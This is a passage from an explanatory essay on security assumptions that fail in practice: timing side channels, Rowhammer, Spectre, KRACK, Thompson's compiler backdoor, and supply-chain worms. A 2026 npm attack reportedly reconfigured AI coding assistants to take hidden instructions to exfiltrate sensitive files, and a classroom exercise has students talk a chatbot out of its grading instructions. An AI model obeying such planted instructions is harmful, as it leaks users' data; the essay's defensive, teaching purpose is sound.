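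Schneier noted that a competent analyst can break most amateur ciphers after a short review, and that nobody looks again at most of the ones that survive. An unbroken cipher may therefore be strong, or no capable person may have studied it. Bernstein makes the same point about the 36 submissions he counted as unbroken, and warns that the true failure rate could be much higher than 48 percent.

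## How do attacks get past systems that are correct on paper?

Cryptographers who attack a cipher such as AES mostly treat it as a mathematical function that turns a key and a message into an encrypted message. A computer that calculates this function also takes time, draws power and leaves data in its memory. The cipher's definition covers none of this, so even a cipher that has survived decades of public attack may leak its key when it runs on a real machine.

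Engineers build computers in layers, and those who work on each layer rely on a simplified description, or abstraction, of the layer below. A programmer thinks of memory as a row of numbered boxes that each keep whatever a program last put in them, but a chip designer knows that the boxes hold tiny electric charges that leak away. Nobody could write a large program without such abstractions, but relying on one means assuming that the details it leaves out don't matter.

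### Timing a secret exponent

In RSA and several other public-key systems, the owner of a secret key raises a number to a secret power, divides the result by a public number and keeps the remainder. An eavesdropper may know both the starting number and the public number, but if the numbers are large she has no practical way to calculate the secret power.

The computer can work through the bits of the exponent from left to right, beginning with a result of 1. If a bit is 1, it multiplies the result by the starting number. Whether the bit is 1 or 0, it then squares the result before moving to the next bit. Suppose the starting number is 5, the public number is 33 and the secret exponent is 13, which is 1101 in binary.

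| Bit | Multiply by 5 | Square |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 5 = 5 | 5² = 25 |
| 1 | 25 × 5 = 125, remainder 26 | 26² = 676, remainder 16 |
| 0 | Skipped | 16² = 256, remainder 25 |
| 1 | 25 × 5 = 125, remainder 26 | Not needed |

When a program raises a number to a secret exponent one bit at a time, each 1 bit needs a multiplication that a 0 bit skips, so 1101 takes longer than 1001. The total time shows roughly how many bits are 1. Paul Kocher's 1996 paper *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* showed how to recover the whole exponent from timing, though it noted that intuition might suggest nothing beyond that rough count would leak.

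Kocher's timing attack works because multiplying some numbers takes slightly longer than multiplying others. He timed a million multiplications of 512-bit numbers on a 120-MHz Pentium. Each took 1,168 microseconds on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 12 microseconds. An attacker who knows the software and the starting number can calculate how long any particular multiplication should take.

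Suppose that the computer uses the exponent 1101 with numbers of this size. The first bit is always 1, and multiplying 1 by the starting number takes almost no time. The computer then does five slow operations: square, multiply, square, square, multiply. If their times are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up, so the total has a variance of 5 × 12² = 720. The attacker finds the second bit like this:

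1. She records the total time for many different starting numbers.
2. For each one, she calculates how long the first squaring took and subtracts it. Four operations remain, with a variance of 576.
3. She calculates how long the next multiplication would take if the second bit were 1, and subtracts that too.
4. If the bit is 1, she has removed the time of a multiplication that really happened, and the variance falls to 432. If the bit were 0, she would have subtracted the time of a multiplication that never happened, and the variance would rise by 144 instead.

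By Kocher's method of approximation, a hundred accurate timings would give the attacker the right second bit more than 99% of the time. She then uses the same timings to find the third bit.

A longer exponent needs more timings, because more unknown operations hide each bit. Kocher tested a 256-bit exponent with software that handled two bits at a time. The whole calculation took about 0.42 seconds, with a standard deviation of 235 microseconds. With *j* timings, his formula gives the chance of preferring the right value for the first pair of bits to a wrong one as

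Φ(√(j ÷ 252)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed variable is less than *z* standard deviations above its mean. The 252 is twice the number of steps still unexplained. For 250 timings the formula gives 84 percent, and Kocher measured 88.5 percent. About 1,400 timings would raise it to 99 percent. The attacker can also notice her mistakes, because after one wrong guess none of her later predictions fit the timings.

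Timing is a side channel, a physical effect that leaks information outside a system's intended outputs. Morris and Thompson closed a simple timing channel on Unix by making the computer take equally long to refuse a login whether or not the user name was real.

### Memory that changes when a program reads its neighbour

Treating memory as numbered boxes also implies that reading one box never changes another. Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014) showed in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* that this is false for most of the memory chips they tested.

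A computer's main memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell and arranges the cells in rows. The charges leak, so the computer refreshes every row at regular intervals. It also has to open a whole row to read any part of it. If a program opens and closes the same row many times between refreshes, the electrical disturbance can flip bits in the rows next to it. This effect, called Rowhammer, became worse as manufacturers made cells smaller and packed them closer together. *RowHammer* (2016), the researchers' summary of their own tests, reports such errors in 110 of 129 memory modules, or 85 percent, including every module made in 2012 or 2013.

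Google researchers later turned Rowhammer into a working attack. They suspected, eWeek reported, that memory vendors had considered it "only a reliability issue" and too difficult to exploit. Vendors had some reason to think so, since an ordinary program seldom opens one row so many times in a fraction of a second.

An attacker can cause these bit flips on purpose. Mutlu and Kim point out in *RowHammer* that the flips occur at consistently predictable places, so an attacker can find the weak cells first and then get the operating system to store something important there. For example, the operating system keeps tables in memory that record which parts of memory each program may use, and one flipped bit can give a program access it was denied. Google's researchers gained higher privileges on a test machine by getting it to run code from memory that should have held only data.

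A perfect reference monitor would not stop Rowhammer, because the attacker has permission for every read. The proofs of the seL4 kernel don't rule it out either, since they assume the hardware works correctly.

### Did the repairs to memory hold?

Manufacturers responded with Target Row Refresh (TRR), which uses a few counters to detect rows that a program opens too often and refreshes the neighbouring rows early. *Thunderhammer* (2025) explains that TRR stops simple attacks on DDR4, the generation before DDR5. But a chip with only a few counters can't track every row. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* describes how the TRRespass attack got past TRR by hammering many rows at once. Other researchers then found more efficient hammering patterns.

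DDR5 chips have better versions of TRR, and manufacturers keep the details secret. In *Phoenix*, Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026) worked out how these versions operate and found far fewer blind spots than in DDR4. The remaining ones are so spread out that an attack has to stay in step with thousands of refreshes. Their attack, also called Phoenix, detects when it has missed a refresh and corrects its timing. It flipped bits in all 15 DDR5 devices they tested and gave them full control of an ordinary computer with default settings in as little as 109 seconds.

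SecurityWeek's *Rowhammer Attack Demonstrated Against DDR5* reported that all 15 devices tested came from SK Hynix, the largest maker of this kind of memory, so the result doesn't show that other makers' chips are equally weak. DDR5 chips also correct some errors on their own, but the Phoenix team told The Hacker News (*RowHammer Attack*, 2025) that this correction does not stop Rowhammer. Google explained that engineers had designed such corrections for reliability, not security.

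Marazzi and colleagues want chips to count how often a program opens each row, so that an attacker can't escape notice by using more rows than the chip can track. The industry has approved a standard for this, called PRAC. DDR5 computers did not yet support PRAC when Google described Phoenix, so nobody knew how well the standard would work in ordinary use.

PRAC may also create a new side channel. If memory pauses after a program has opened a row too many times, an attacker who detects the pause from another program learns something about how the row was used. *An Empirical Framework for Quantifying DRAM Read-Disturbance-Induced System Failure Probability (QRD)* (2026) cites a paper by Woo and colleagues on timing attacks against PRAC.

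Researchers have also extended Rowhammer to other parts of the computer. A University of Toronto group demonstrated it in 2025 on graphics processors, which have their own memory, according to SecurityWeek. *Thunderhammer* reports flipping bits through PCIe and Thunderbolt, which connect expansion cards and plug-in devices to a computer.

### Processors that leave traces of cancelled work

A processor may need several hundred clock cycles to fetch a value from main memory. If the next step depends on that value, a modern processor predicts the outcome and starts work on the predicted path, which is called speculative execution. If the prediction turns out to be wrong, the processor discards the results and goes back. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) reports that people had "previously assumed" these errors had no effect on security.

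When a processor cancels work, the data it fetched during that work stays in its cache. Reading from the cache is much quicker than reading from main memory, so a program can find out what is in the cache by timing its own reads.

Suppose that a program keeps a list of 100 entries and gives users any entry they ask for, after checking that the number they supply is in range. In a Spectre attack, the attacker does the following:

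1. He asks for valid entries again and again, until the processor predicts that the check will succeed.
2. He asks for an entry far beyond the end of the list, at a place in memory that holds a secret. He also arranges for the length of the list to be missing from the cache, so that the check takes a long time.
3. The processor goes ahead without waiting for the check and reads one byte of the secret, which is a number from 0 to 255. The program's next instruction uses that number to choose one of 256 places in another table, and the processor fetches the data there.
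4. The check fails, and the processor discards its results, but the data from the chosen place stays in the cache.
5. The attacker times a read from each of the 256 places. The fastest one reveals the byte.

The program never gives the attacker a wrong answer, and its check is correct. The attack only requires the program to contain a suitable series of instructions, which programmers may have written for harmless reasons. Kocher and colleagues built a test program and read all of its memory. They also wrote web page code in JavaScript that read data from the browser running it. Their attacks worked on processors from Intel and AMD and on the Arm-based processors in several mobile phones.

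Meltdown, which researchers announced at the same time, works without suitable instructions in the victim's program. *Meltdown* (Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) showed that on Intel processors made since 2010, an ordinary program could read the kernel's memory and briefly work with the data before the processor enforced the access restriction. Because the kernel usually has access to all of physical memory, an attacker could read almost everything in the machine's memory. At the fastest rate, 503 kilobytes per second, reading a gigabyte would take about 33 minutes.

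Lipp and colleagues point out that the abstract definition of how the processor should compute has no security problem. That definition covers the results a program receives, and a processor with the Meltdown flaw returns the correct results. The flaw appears only in the hardware, where the cache holds evidence of results the processor discarded.

The repair for Meltdown, KAISER, already existed. Researchers had designed it to stop a different leak, which revealed where the kernel was in memory. As *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020) explains, KAISER essentially removes the kernel from each program's address space (the memory that the program's instructions can refer to), so Meltdown has almost nothing to read. Operating systems had kept the kernel there to speed up switching between a program and the kernel, so KAISER gives up some of that speed.

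KAISER doesn't stop Spectre, in which the victim's program leaks memory that it has permission to read. Researchers also kept finding similar leaks. *Fallout* (Minkin, Moghimi and colleagues, 2019) showed that an attacker could extract data the kernel had just written. The data leaked from the store buffer, a part of the processor that nobody had examined for such leaks. By the time *Penetrating Shields* reviewed the field in 2023, researchers had demonstrated many more variants of Spectre and Meltdown. Engineers were again repairing flaws one at a time, as the owners of the Air Force's computers had done in the 1970s.

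### A Wi-Fi protocol with two correct proofs

WPA2, which replaced WEP for encrypting Wi-Fi, also varies the encryption with packet numbers. Its numbers go up to 2⁴⁸ instead of 2²⁴, so a network that could use up WEP's numbers in five hours would need almost 10,000 years to use up WPA2's.

Before sending data, a laptop and a router agree on a key through a handshake of four messages:

1. The router sends a nonce.
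2. The laptop sends its own nonce. Each side combines the two nonces with a secret they already share, such as one based on the Wi-Fi password, to calculate the same new key.
3. The router confirms that it has the key. The laptop installs the key and sets its packet counter to zero.
4. The laptop confirms this, and the router installs the key too.

In 2005, He and colleagues proved that the WPA2 handshake produces a secret key even if an attacker alters and replays messages. Other researchers had proved that WPA2's encryption is secure as long as nobody uses the same packet number twice with the same key. In 2017, Vanhoef and Piessens broke WPA2 in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* without contradicting either proof.

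In the KRACK attack, the attacker relays messages between the laptop and the router but blocks the fourth one. The router gets no reply, so it sends its third message again. By then the laptop may have encrypted some packets. When the repeated message arrives, the laptop reinstalls the same key and resets its counter to zero, so its next packets reuse the earlier numbers. The attacker can then compare packets encrypted with the same key and number, as with WEP, and eventually decrypt the traffic.

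WPA2 was secure only if every device installed each key once, and neither the proof about its handshake nor the proof about its encryption covered that condition. The handshake proof still holds because the attacker never learns the key. The encryption proof also holds, but it assumes that packet numbers never repeat, which the handshake didn't guarantee. Lowe's attack on the Needham–Schroeder protocol had succeeded in much the same way, because the designers had wrongly assumed that every user was honest.

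In *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), the cryptographer Matthew Green blamed the IEEE, the organization behind the standard, for the flaw going unnoticed, because it wrote the standard in private meetings and made it hard for outside researchers to get a copy. The standard also had no formal description of the steps a device should follow, so programmers pieced them together from scattered fragments. On Android 6, the repeated message made the device install a key of all zeros, which was much worse than reusing a good key. Apple's iOS and Microsoft's Windows rejected the repeated message.

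Green also thought that few people had analysed the handshake and the encryption together because the number of cases grows exponentially. A reader disagreed, arguing that combining the proofs wasn't hard and that the IEEE would have found the bug if it had demanded a proof before approving the protocol.

Later work partly supports them both. Vanhoef and Piessens proposed repairs in 2017, with only informal arguments that they worked, and the IEEE adopted a slightly different one. In 2018 they defeated all of these repairs, using features such as Wi-Fi's power-saving mode. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger then built the first model detailed enough to reveal KRACK, in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (2020). They had to drop the usual assumption of perfect encryption and let the attacker exploit repeated packet numbers. With the help of a computer program, they proved that some of the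 later repairs keep the keys secret and protect the handshake. The combined proof was therefore possible, but nobody published one until three years after the attack. The proof also covers only the design of WPA2, so it wouldn't detect a programming mistake like Android's.

### Which gaps can a list of assumptions reveal?

Coral's advice to write out the safety story could have prevented a failure like WPA2's. A published proof already included the condition that packet numbers never repeat. Anyone who had asked which part of the standard enforced that condition would have had to look at what resets the packet counter.

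Rowhammer is harder to catch by listing assumptions. A careful designer would have listed "the hardware works", but nobody can check an assumption that broad by thinking about it. Kim and colleagues had to test real chips to find out which physical assumption was false.

Before 1996, few designers would have listed "the running time doesn't depend on the key" as an assumption, because the mathematical description of a cipher doesn't include running time. Kocher's paper made that assumption easy to add. But a programmer who added it in 1996, and made sure it held for every instruction in his program, could still have missed that processors leave traces of instructions they later cancel.

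A proof is still valuable when its assumptions are uncertain. Reviewers who accept the proofs about WPA2 don't need to search the handshake for a way to steal the key, so they can concentrate on what the proofs leave out. Most of the remaining work is experimental and has to be redone whenever the hardware changes.

### Constant-time code and its costs

The repairs to Spectre mostly blocked particular leaks. Programmers can protect against a whole class of timing attacks by writing constant-time code, which runs the same instructions and uses the same memory addresses whatever the secret is. In the exponent example, the computer would always do the multiplication, then calculate

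(bit × new value) + ((1 − bit) × old value).

This gives the new value if the bit is 1 and the old value if it is 0, without skipping any step.

In the software that Kocher tested, a 256-bit exponent needed about 352 multiplications and squarings. Always doing the multiplications that the software sometimes skips would raise this to 384, or 9 percent more. Kocher warned that the total time would still vary, because each operation takes longer for some numbers than for others. To prevent this, every operation would have to take as long as the slowest. If they all took 1,300 microseconds, a little longer than almost any he measured, the whole calculation would take about a fifth longer than it did originally.

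Constant-time code is also hard to write. A compiler that tries to speed up a program may reintroduce differences in timing, and so may the cache. Kocher therefore considered two other defences:

- **Random delays.** These only force the attacker to collect more timings. If 1,000 timings are enough against a system whose times have a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds, adding random delays with a standard deviation of one second would raise the number to about 10 million. Kocher didn't think that was enough.
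- **Blinding.** The computer multiplies the starting number by a random value before the calculation and corrects the answer afterwards. The attacker no longer knows which numbers the computer is multiplying, so she can't predict how long each step should take. This adds about four operations to the 352, or roughly 1 percent. The average time still reveals how many bits of the exponent are 1, and Kocher didn't claim that blinding provably prevents timing attacks.

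Blinding takes much less computation, but it protects only calculations whose inputs the computer can disguise and whose results it can then correct. Constant-time code is useful for almost any calculation with a secret, but it assumes that the processor runs only the instructions the program calls for. Spectre showed that this assumption can fail. After a wrong prediction, the processor may briefly use a secret as a memory address, even if a correct run of the program never does. Kocher and colleagues listed defences against timing attacks among the protections that speculative execution undermines.

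They concluded that sound repairs would require changing processors and the published descriptions programmers work from. These descriptions would have to specify which traces of a calculation a processor may leave, so that programmers know which instructions are safe to use on secret data.

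## How far back does trust in software reach?

A programmer who writes constant-time code relies on her compiler not to undo her work by accident. A compiler could also be designed to change her program, and her source code would show no trace of it. Ken Thompson, who created Unix with Dennis Ritchie and designed its password system with Morris, explained how in his Turing Award lecture. The published version, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), builds in three stages what he called the cutest program he ever wrote.

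The trick depends on the difference between a program's source code and its executable, the long string of numbers that the compiler produces and the processor runs. Reviewers nearly always read the source code.

### Three stages

**A program that prints itself.** Thompson began with a puzzle from his college days, which was to write a program whose output is its own source code. Plain English can do the same thing:

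> Write the following words, then write them again in quotation marks: "Write the following words, then write them again in quotation marks:"

A program can produce an exact copy of itself by storing its own text and using it twice, once as instructions and once as material to copy. Thompson noted that the program can carry any amount of extra text, which it will copy too.

The compiler for the programming language C is itself written in C, so people use the old compiler to translate the source of the new one. Suppose Thompson wants C to accept the symbol `\v` for a vertical tab, which is character number 11. If he writes in the compiler's source that `\v` means `\v`, the old compiler rejects it as an unknown symbol. So he writes 11 instead, compiles the source and installs the result. He can then replace the 11 with `\v`, because the new compiler translates that symbol correctly. The number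 11 no longer appears in the source, but each later compiler gets it from the one that compiled it.

**A compiler that plants a back door.** Thompson combined the two ideas:

1. He adds code to the compiler's source that recognizes the Unix login program and makes it accept a password of his choice for any account.
2. He adds a second piece of code that recognizes the compiler's own source and inserts both pieces into it, using the self-copying trick.
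3. He compiles this source with the ordinary compiler and installs the result.
4. He deletes both pieces from the source.

The source code is now as it was at the start, so reading it reveals nothing. But the installed compiler still adds the back door when it compiles the login program, and it produces another infected compiler when it compiles the clean compiler source. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". He added that somebody could play the same trick in the microcode, the instructions built into a processor, so his conclusion, taken literally, would rule out using a computer at all.

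### Did anyone ever do it?

Thompson credited the idea to an "Unknown Air Force Document". The document was Karger and Schell's 1974 report on Multics, and they sent him a new copy after the lecture came out. They had advised customers to protect themselves against trap doors by recompiling the system from source, and the Pentagon's contract required Honeywell to deliver the source for that purpose. But they pointed out that a trap door in the compiler would survive recompilation. They guessed that such a trap door would cost about five times as much as their other trap doors, and that a foreign agent would consider even several hundred times the price trivial.

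Thompson tried his altered compiler on another group at Bell Laboratories. Schneier wrote in *Countering "Trusting Trust"* (Schneier on Security, 2006) that the victims never noticed, even when they examined the executables, because the compiler had also changed the program they used to examine them. Cox pieced together a different story from several retellings in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023). In that account, the group noticed that its compiler got bigger each time it compiled itself, because a bug added one byte to a piece of stored text. The group eventually got a clean compiler, although Thompson says they never worked out what had been wrong.

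Russ Cox, who led the development of the programming language Go, asked Thompson for the code and got it, after Thompson remarked at a conference in 2023 that nobody had ever asked. It consists of 99 lines of C and a 20-line script, both dated June 1975. Cox ran it on a simulated Unix machine of the period. The ordinary compiler was 10,724 bytes long and the infected one 12,918. When he compiled the clean source with the infected compiler, the result was again 12,918 bytes, and after rebuilding the login program he could log in as the administrator with the password "codenih". An owner who knew the right size would have noticed the extra 2,194 bytes, but one who had only ever had the infected compiler would have seen the same size every time.

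Attackers have used a similar method in practice. Win32.Induc.A, a worm discovered in 2009, attacked the compiler for the language Delphi, so developers unknowingly put the worm into the programs they compiled, according to lecture notes from NYU.

### Checking one compiler with another

Diverse double-compiling is a defense against Thompson's attack. Henry Spencer suggested the idea in a few sentences in 1998. David A. Wheeler named it and developed it in a 2005 conference paper, *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, and a dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009). Schneier wrote in 2006 that "everyone knows that there's no defense" against the attack, but then recommended a paper that described one.

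The tester starts with the suspect compiler's executable, A, which its makers say they produced by using the compiler to compile its own source code. The tester also needs a second compiler, T, from different makers.

1. She compiles A's source with A. If the result isn't identical to A, she doesn't yet have the right source or settings, and must find out why before going on.
2. She compiles A's source with T and calls the result B. B and A contain different instructions because different compilers produced them, but they should do the same job. Wheeler compares this to two compilers translating a program that prints 2 + 2. The two executables differ, but both print 4.
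3. She compiles A's source with B and calls the result C. B should turn that source into exactly the same executable as an honest A would.
4. She compares C with A, bit by bit.

| Step | If A is honest | If A contains Thompson's back door |
|---|---|---|
| Compile the source with A | A | A again, so this check finds nothing |
| Compile the source with T | B, clean | B, clean |
| Compile the source with B | C, identical to A | C, clean and so different from A |

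The last two steps never run A, so nothing hidden in A can affect C. The tester doesn't have to use T for her everyday work, so T can be slow and primitive, as long as it can compile this one program.

Wheeler gave a computer-checked proof that if C and A are identical and his assumptions hold, A does what its source specifies. The source itself could still be harmful, so somebody has to read it. The tester also has to trust her machine, the program that compares the files, and the way she obtained the files. Above all, she has to assume that T doesn't contain the same hidden code as A.

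That last assumption resembles the often false assumption that layers of defence fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that programs written separately to the same specification tend to fail on the same inputs. Wheeler replied that two teams may easily make the same mistake, but they won't both write the same self-copying back door by accident. The defender also, unusually, has the advantage of surprise, because an attacker would have to plant matching code in every compiler that a tester might choose, including any that she wrote herself and never published.

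Wheeler tested the method on four compilers. One was a small Lisp compiler with a deliberate back door, which the comparison exposed at once. Another, tcc, had no back door, but its files at first failed to match because of two bugs, one of which left two unused bytes holding whatever was in memory. A mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove an attack.

Wheeler's largest test was GCC, the standard compiler on Linux, with a compiler from Intel as T. He and a colleague first tried to check the copy of GCC that came with Fedora, a version of Linux, but Fedora's developers hadn't recorded enough about how they built it, so Wheeler had to build a fresh copy from an older release. The files still differed because GCC's build process skipped a library that its documentation said it rebuilt. After he fixed this, the results matched exactly. The test shows that the method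 works on a large compiler, but not that the copies of GCC people were using in 2009 were clean.

### Builds that anyone can repeat

Fedora's missing records are an example of a wider problem, which is that builds are often not reproducible. A build is reproducible if anybody who compiles the same source in the same way gets exactly the same executable. Compilers often prevent this by putting the date, the folder or the user's name into their output. In Cox's experiment, two infected compilers differed only because he had given their source files different names. Volunteers in the Reproducible Builds project collect ways of removing such differences.

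Go's developers publish programs that let anyone rebuild its compiler and compare the result with the official one. They also never require the compiler to compile itself. A sceptic can start with version 1.4, which is a C program, use it to compile version 1.5, and so on up to the current version. Cox argues that this leaves nowhere to hide a back door. The C compiler that builds version 1.4 could still contain one, but the sceptic can choose that compiler, as in Wheeler's method.

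Other programmers want to start from a program small enough for a person to check by eye. Nieuwenhuizen (2023), in *Blog post about a talk by Ken Thompson*, was puzzled that Cox hadn't mentioned their work on this, known as bootstrappable builds. Guix, a version of Linux, starts from a 357-byte executable, which fits on a page as 714 hexadecimal digits and does little more than turn such digits into bytes. The Guix developers use it to build a slightly more capable translator, use that to build another, and continue until they have a simple C compiler, an old version of GCC and finally a modern one. According to a forum comment in *That Time Ken Thompson Wrote a Backdoor into the C Compiler*, Thompson's lecture was one of the motives for this work. The comment also says that the builds are run by a ready-made copy of the language Guile, which is an exception to the process. The builds also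 rely on a processor and a kernel that somebody else made.

### Transitive trust

Transitive trust means that whoever relies on a program also relies on everything its makers relied on, including their tools, their libraries, and the people who maintain those libraries. ESLint, which many programmers use to check JavaScript code, depends on file-entry-cache, which depends on flat-cache, which depends on keyv. Anyone who installs ESLint also trusts the maintainers of all three, probably without knowing their names. All these components are part of the trusted computing base, though few designers would list them.

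In December 2020, the security company FireEye announced that spies had broken into it through Orion, a network-monitoring product made by SolarWinds. FireEye had become suspicious when someone registered a new phone to log in as one of its employees. The spies, whom the US government later identified as Russian foreign intelligence, had got into the server where SolarWinds compiled Orion. CrowdStrike, another security company, found a program they had left there. It waited for each build to begin, replaced one source file with a version containing a back door, and put the original back afterwards. SolarWinds then added its digital signature, which customers relied on to tell that an update was genuine.

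Up to 18,000 SolarWinds customers installed an infected update. The spies used its back door against far fewer of them. The US government counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. As with Thompson's compiler, the stored source code was clean. A second build on a separate machine would have exposed the change, but only SolarWinds could have made one because its customers didn't have the source code.

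Many Linux systems use XZ Utils to compress files. One unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it for years. In 2021 somebody calling himself Jia Tan began sending useful improvements. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same people, complained that Collin was too slow and urged him to accept help. Tan became a co-maintainer, and in February 2024 he released a version with a back door.

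The harmful code was hidden in files that looked like corrupted test samples. The line that extracted it was in the package Tan released but not in the public source repository, so anyone reading the repository would have missed it. The code targeted SSH, the program administrators use to log in to remote machines. SSH doesn't use XZ Utils itself, but some versions of Linux linked SSH to a system library that did, so a backdoor in a compression tool could let whoever held a secret key take over a server.

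Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, was trying to reduce background activity on a test machine to get precise measurements when he noticed that failed SSH logins were using a surprising amount of processor time. They took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the extra half-second to XZ Utils and remembered some odd error messages from a few weeks earlier. When he published his findings on 29 March 2024, the back door had reached test versions of several Linux systems but almost none of the stable versions that companies run.

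A reproducible build from the released package would not have helped, because anyone repeating the build would have got the same back door. Wheeler's method would not have helped either, since the compiler had not been tampered with. A routine comparison of the package with the public source might have caught the extra line, if somebody had asked why it was there.

### Worms in the package registry

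The largest attacks of 2025 and 2026 were cruder and spread much faster. Most involved npm, the registry from which JavaScript programmers download packages. In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud stole maintainers' passwords and access tokens, then used them to publish infected versions of the maintainers' packages. The US cybersecurity agency CISA counted more than 500 affected packages.

Several successors followed in 2026. Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026) describes 19 packages with names that imitated those of popular ones. The malicious packages changed the settings of AI coding assistants so that the attacker could give the assistants hidden instructions to read and send out sensitive files. In March, attackers compromised Trivy, a program that companies use to scan their software for vulnerabilities. iTnews' *"CanisterWorm"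 supply chain malware attacks npm* reports that a worm then spread to nearly 50 packages, and that the security company Aikido thought the same people might be responsible.

In May, an attacker used a single maintainer's account to publish 639 malicious versions of 323 packages, most of them within 22 minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Pushes Malicious AntV npm Packages via Compromised Maintainer Account* (2026). The worm could also store stolen data in new public folders on the code-sharing site GitHub, and more than 2,500 such folders appeared. The security company StepSecurity treated this as the minimum number of victims. But the true number could be lower, because the worm might create several folders with one stolen token, or higher, because it used the folders only as a fallback.

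The ChainDrop worm of August 2026 began with keyv, the package at the bottom of the ESLint chain. The Russian report *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026) counted 2,212 malicious releases of 444 packages, and 1,703 packages that depended on keyv. The attackers took over the automated process that produces keyv's releases and published through "Trusted Publishers", a mechanism meant to ensure that only a project's own build service can publish its packages. The mechanism worked correctly, because the malicious releases came from that service. npm lets packages run a script during installation, so installing an infected package ran the worm immediately. The worm then searched more than 140 places on the computer for passwords and tokens.

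Other early counts were higher. Antipov (2026), in *Крупнейшая хакерская атака 2026 года*, gave 1,000 packages, and TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* cited a higher figure from Aikido, so the total is uncertain. The two billion monthly installs in Muncaster's (2026) *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* sound more alarming than they should. Three packages, keyv, flat-cache and file-entry-cache, account for about 450 million downloads a week, or 1.9 billion a month, and many of those are the same installation fetching all three. The figure measures how often the packages are normally downloaded, not how many computers the worm infected.

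### Who can check the chain?

Anyone can read open source code, and where builds are reproducible, anyone can confirm that an executable matches it. Cox thinks that "approximately no one" checks the executables. Wheeler didn't expect most users to check compilers themselves either. He proposed that government agencies or other trusted organizations check them and publish the hashes of the executables they had verified. A company could show such an organization its source without publishing it, so the method could have covered a product like Orion.

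Hardware is much harder to check. Wheeler thought his method could work for chips in theory, but no two chips are physically identical, so the tester would have to decide which differences matter. Manufacturers also change the designs, and their contracts forbid the designers to see how. Even if one chip passes, the next one off the production line might not.

The subtitle of Thompson's lecture suggests that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote the software. In the XZ Utils attack, Tan exploited that kind of trust after spending more than two years earning it.

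Cox wrote that nobody needs Thompson's back door because there are far easier ways to attack, and the npm worms support his claim. The defences against them are also simpler. A company can stop packages from running scripts during installation, and can wait a week or two before accepting a new release, since researchers often notice a worm within days. Waiting would have helped less against XZ Utils, whose back door was in public releases for five weeks before it was discovered, and almost not at all against SolarWinds, which distributed infected updates for months before anyone noticed. Attackers can also build in a delay, and some of the imitation packages waited up to four days before starting their main search for secrets. Delaying every update also delays the ones that repair vulnerabilities.

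## Can the security mindset be taught?

Andres Freund found the back door in XZ Utils because he wanted to know why failed logins took an extra half-second. Schneier claimed in his 2008 essay that habits like this are much harder to teach than technical subjects such as cryptography. He gave no data, and most people who disagreed with him also argued from their own experience.

### Do mathematicians already have it?

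Within days, Colin Percival replied in *Security is Mathematics* (2008) that university mathematics departments had been teaching the mindset for centuries. In 1995 he took a compulsory second-year course at Simon Fraser University in which students had to prove what they had taken for granted in calculus. A proof was wrong if it skipped a single case, even if its conclusion was true. The average mark in the first mid-term exam was 29 percent, and only three of about 40 students scored above 50 percent.

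Percival argued that people who write proofs learn to look for the same rare cases that cause most security flaws, such as an exceptionally large input or a connection that closes at the wrong moment. More common bugs are found and fixed before they matter. When he writes security-critical code, he works out in his head how he would prove it correct. The FFmpeg flaw supports his argument, because anyone who had tried to prove that no slice could have the number reserved for "no slice" would have found that the 65,536th slice does.

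But Percival had less evidence that the course taught people to think this way. He said it had a reputation for deciding who would get a mathematics degree, so it may have picked out students who already thought like this and discouraged the rest. A proof also covers only the cases its definitions allow, which is why WPA2 could fail despite its two correct proofs. A mathematics degree is probably good training in checking every case, but less so in asking whether the definitions describe the real machine.

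### Practice on everyday things

Kohno's students at the University of Washington write security reviews of things around them. Schneier's essay mentioned reviews of traffic lights, safe-deposit boxes and dormitory rooms. Students often do this homework early in the term and sometimes repeat it later with a different technology, according to the university's *Computer Security & Privacy Educational Resources and Modules*. In another version, they practise on science fiction. Comparing the early and later reviews could test the teaching, if the person marking them didn't know which came first.

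Other teachers ask for less. For Carleton College's 2025 exercise *Practicing your security mindset*, students read Schneier's essay and post two observations of their own during the term, usually a sentence or two each.

Gregory Conti, who taught at the US military academy at West Point, and James Caroland of the US Navy gave students in a cyber-warfare course a day's notice that they would have to write the first 100 digits of pi from memory. They expected the students to cheat. Boing Boing's *Students assigned to cheat on exam use doctored Little Brother cover* (2012) reports that every student cheated successfully, one of them using a fake cover for a novel. A Temple University teacher used the same idea in 2018, and *Pi Quiz due in class on Tuesday, September 4th* warned students that anyone caught cheating would fail.

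Conti and Caroland explained the problem differently from Schneier. Their article, *Embracing the Kobayashi Maru*, blames honour codes and the threat of expulsion for teaching students to censor their own thinking. On this view, most students can already think like an adversary and only need permission to do it. The exam gives this view some support, since the whole class managed it overnight. But students know a lot about how people cheat in exams, so their success doesn't show that they would find the weak point in a payroll system. Because everybody passed, the exam also can't show who improved.

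The University of Birmingham changed the exercise so that students don't have to break any rules. *Teaching Adversarial Thinking by Having Students Circumvent Exam Rules* (Bowden, Chothia and colleagues, 2024) describes a mock exam that asks for sixty digits of pi, with two weeks' notice. The teachers enforce the rules exactly as written but deliberately leave gaps for students to find. This is closer to attacking a program, which also follows its rules exactly as written. At Duke University, Brinnae Bent has students try to talk a chatbot into giving them an A after she has instructed it not to, according to OpenAI's *the assignment was to hack the grader*.

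### Building a monitor and breaking other people's

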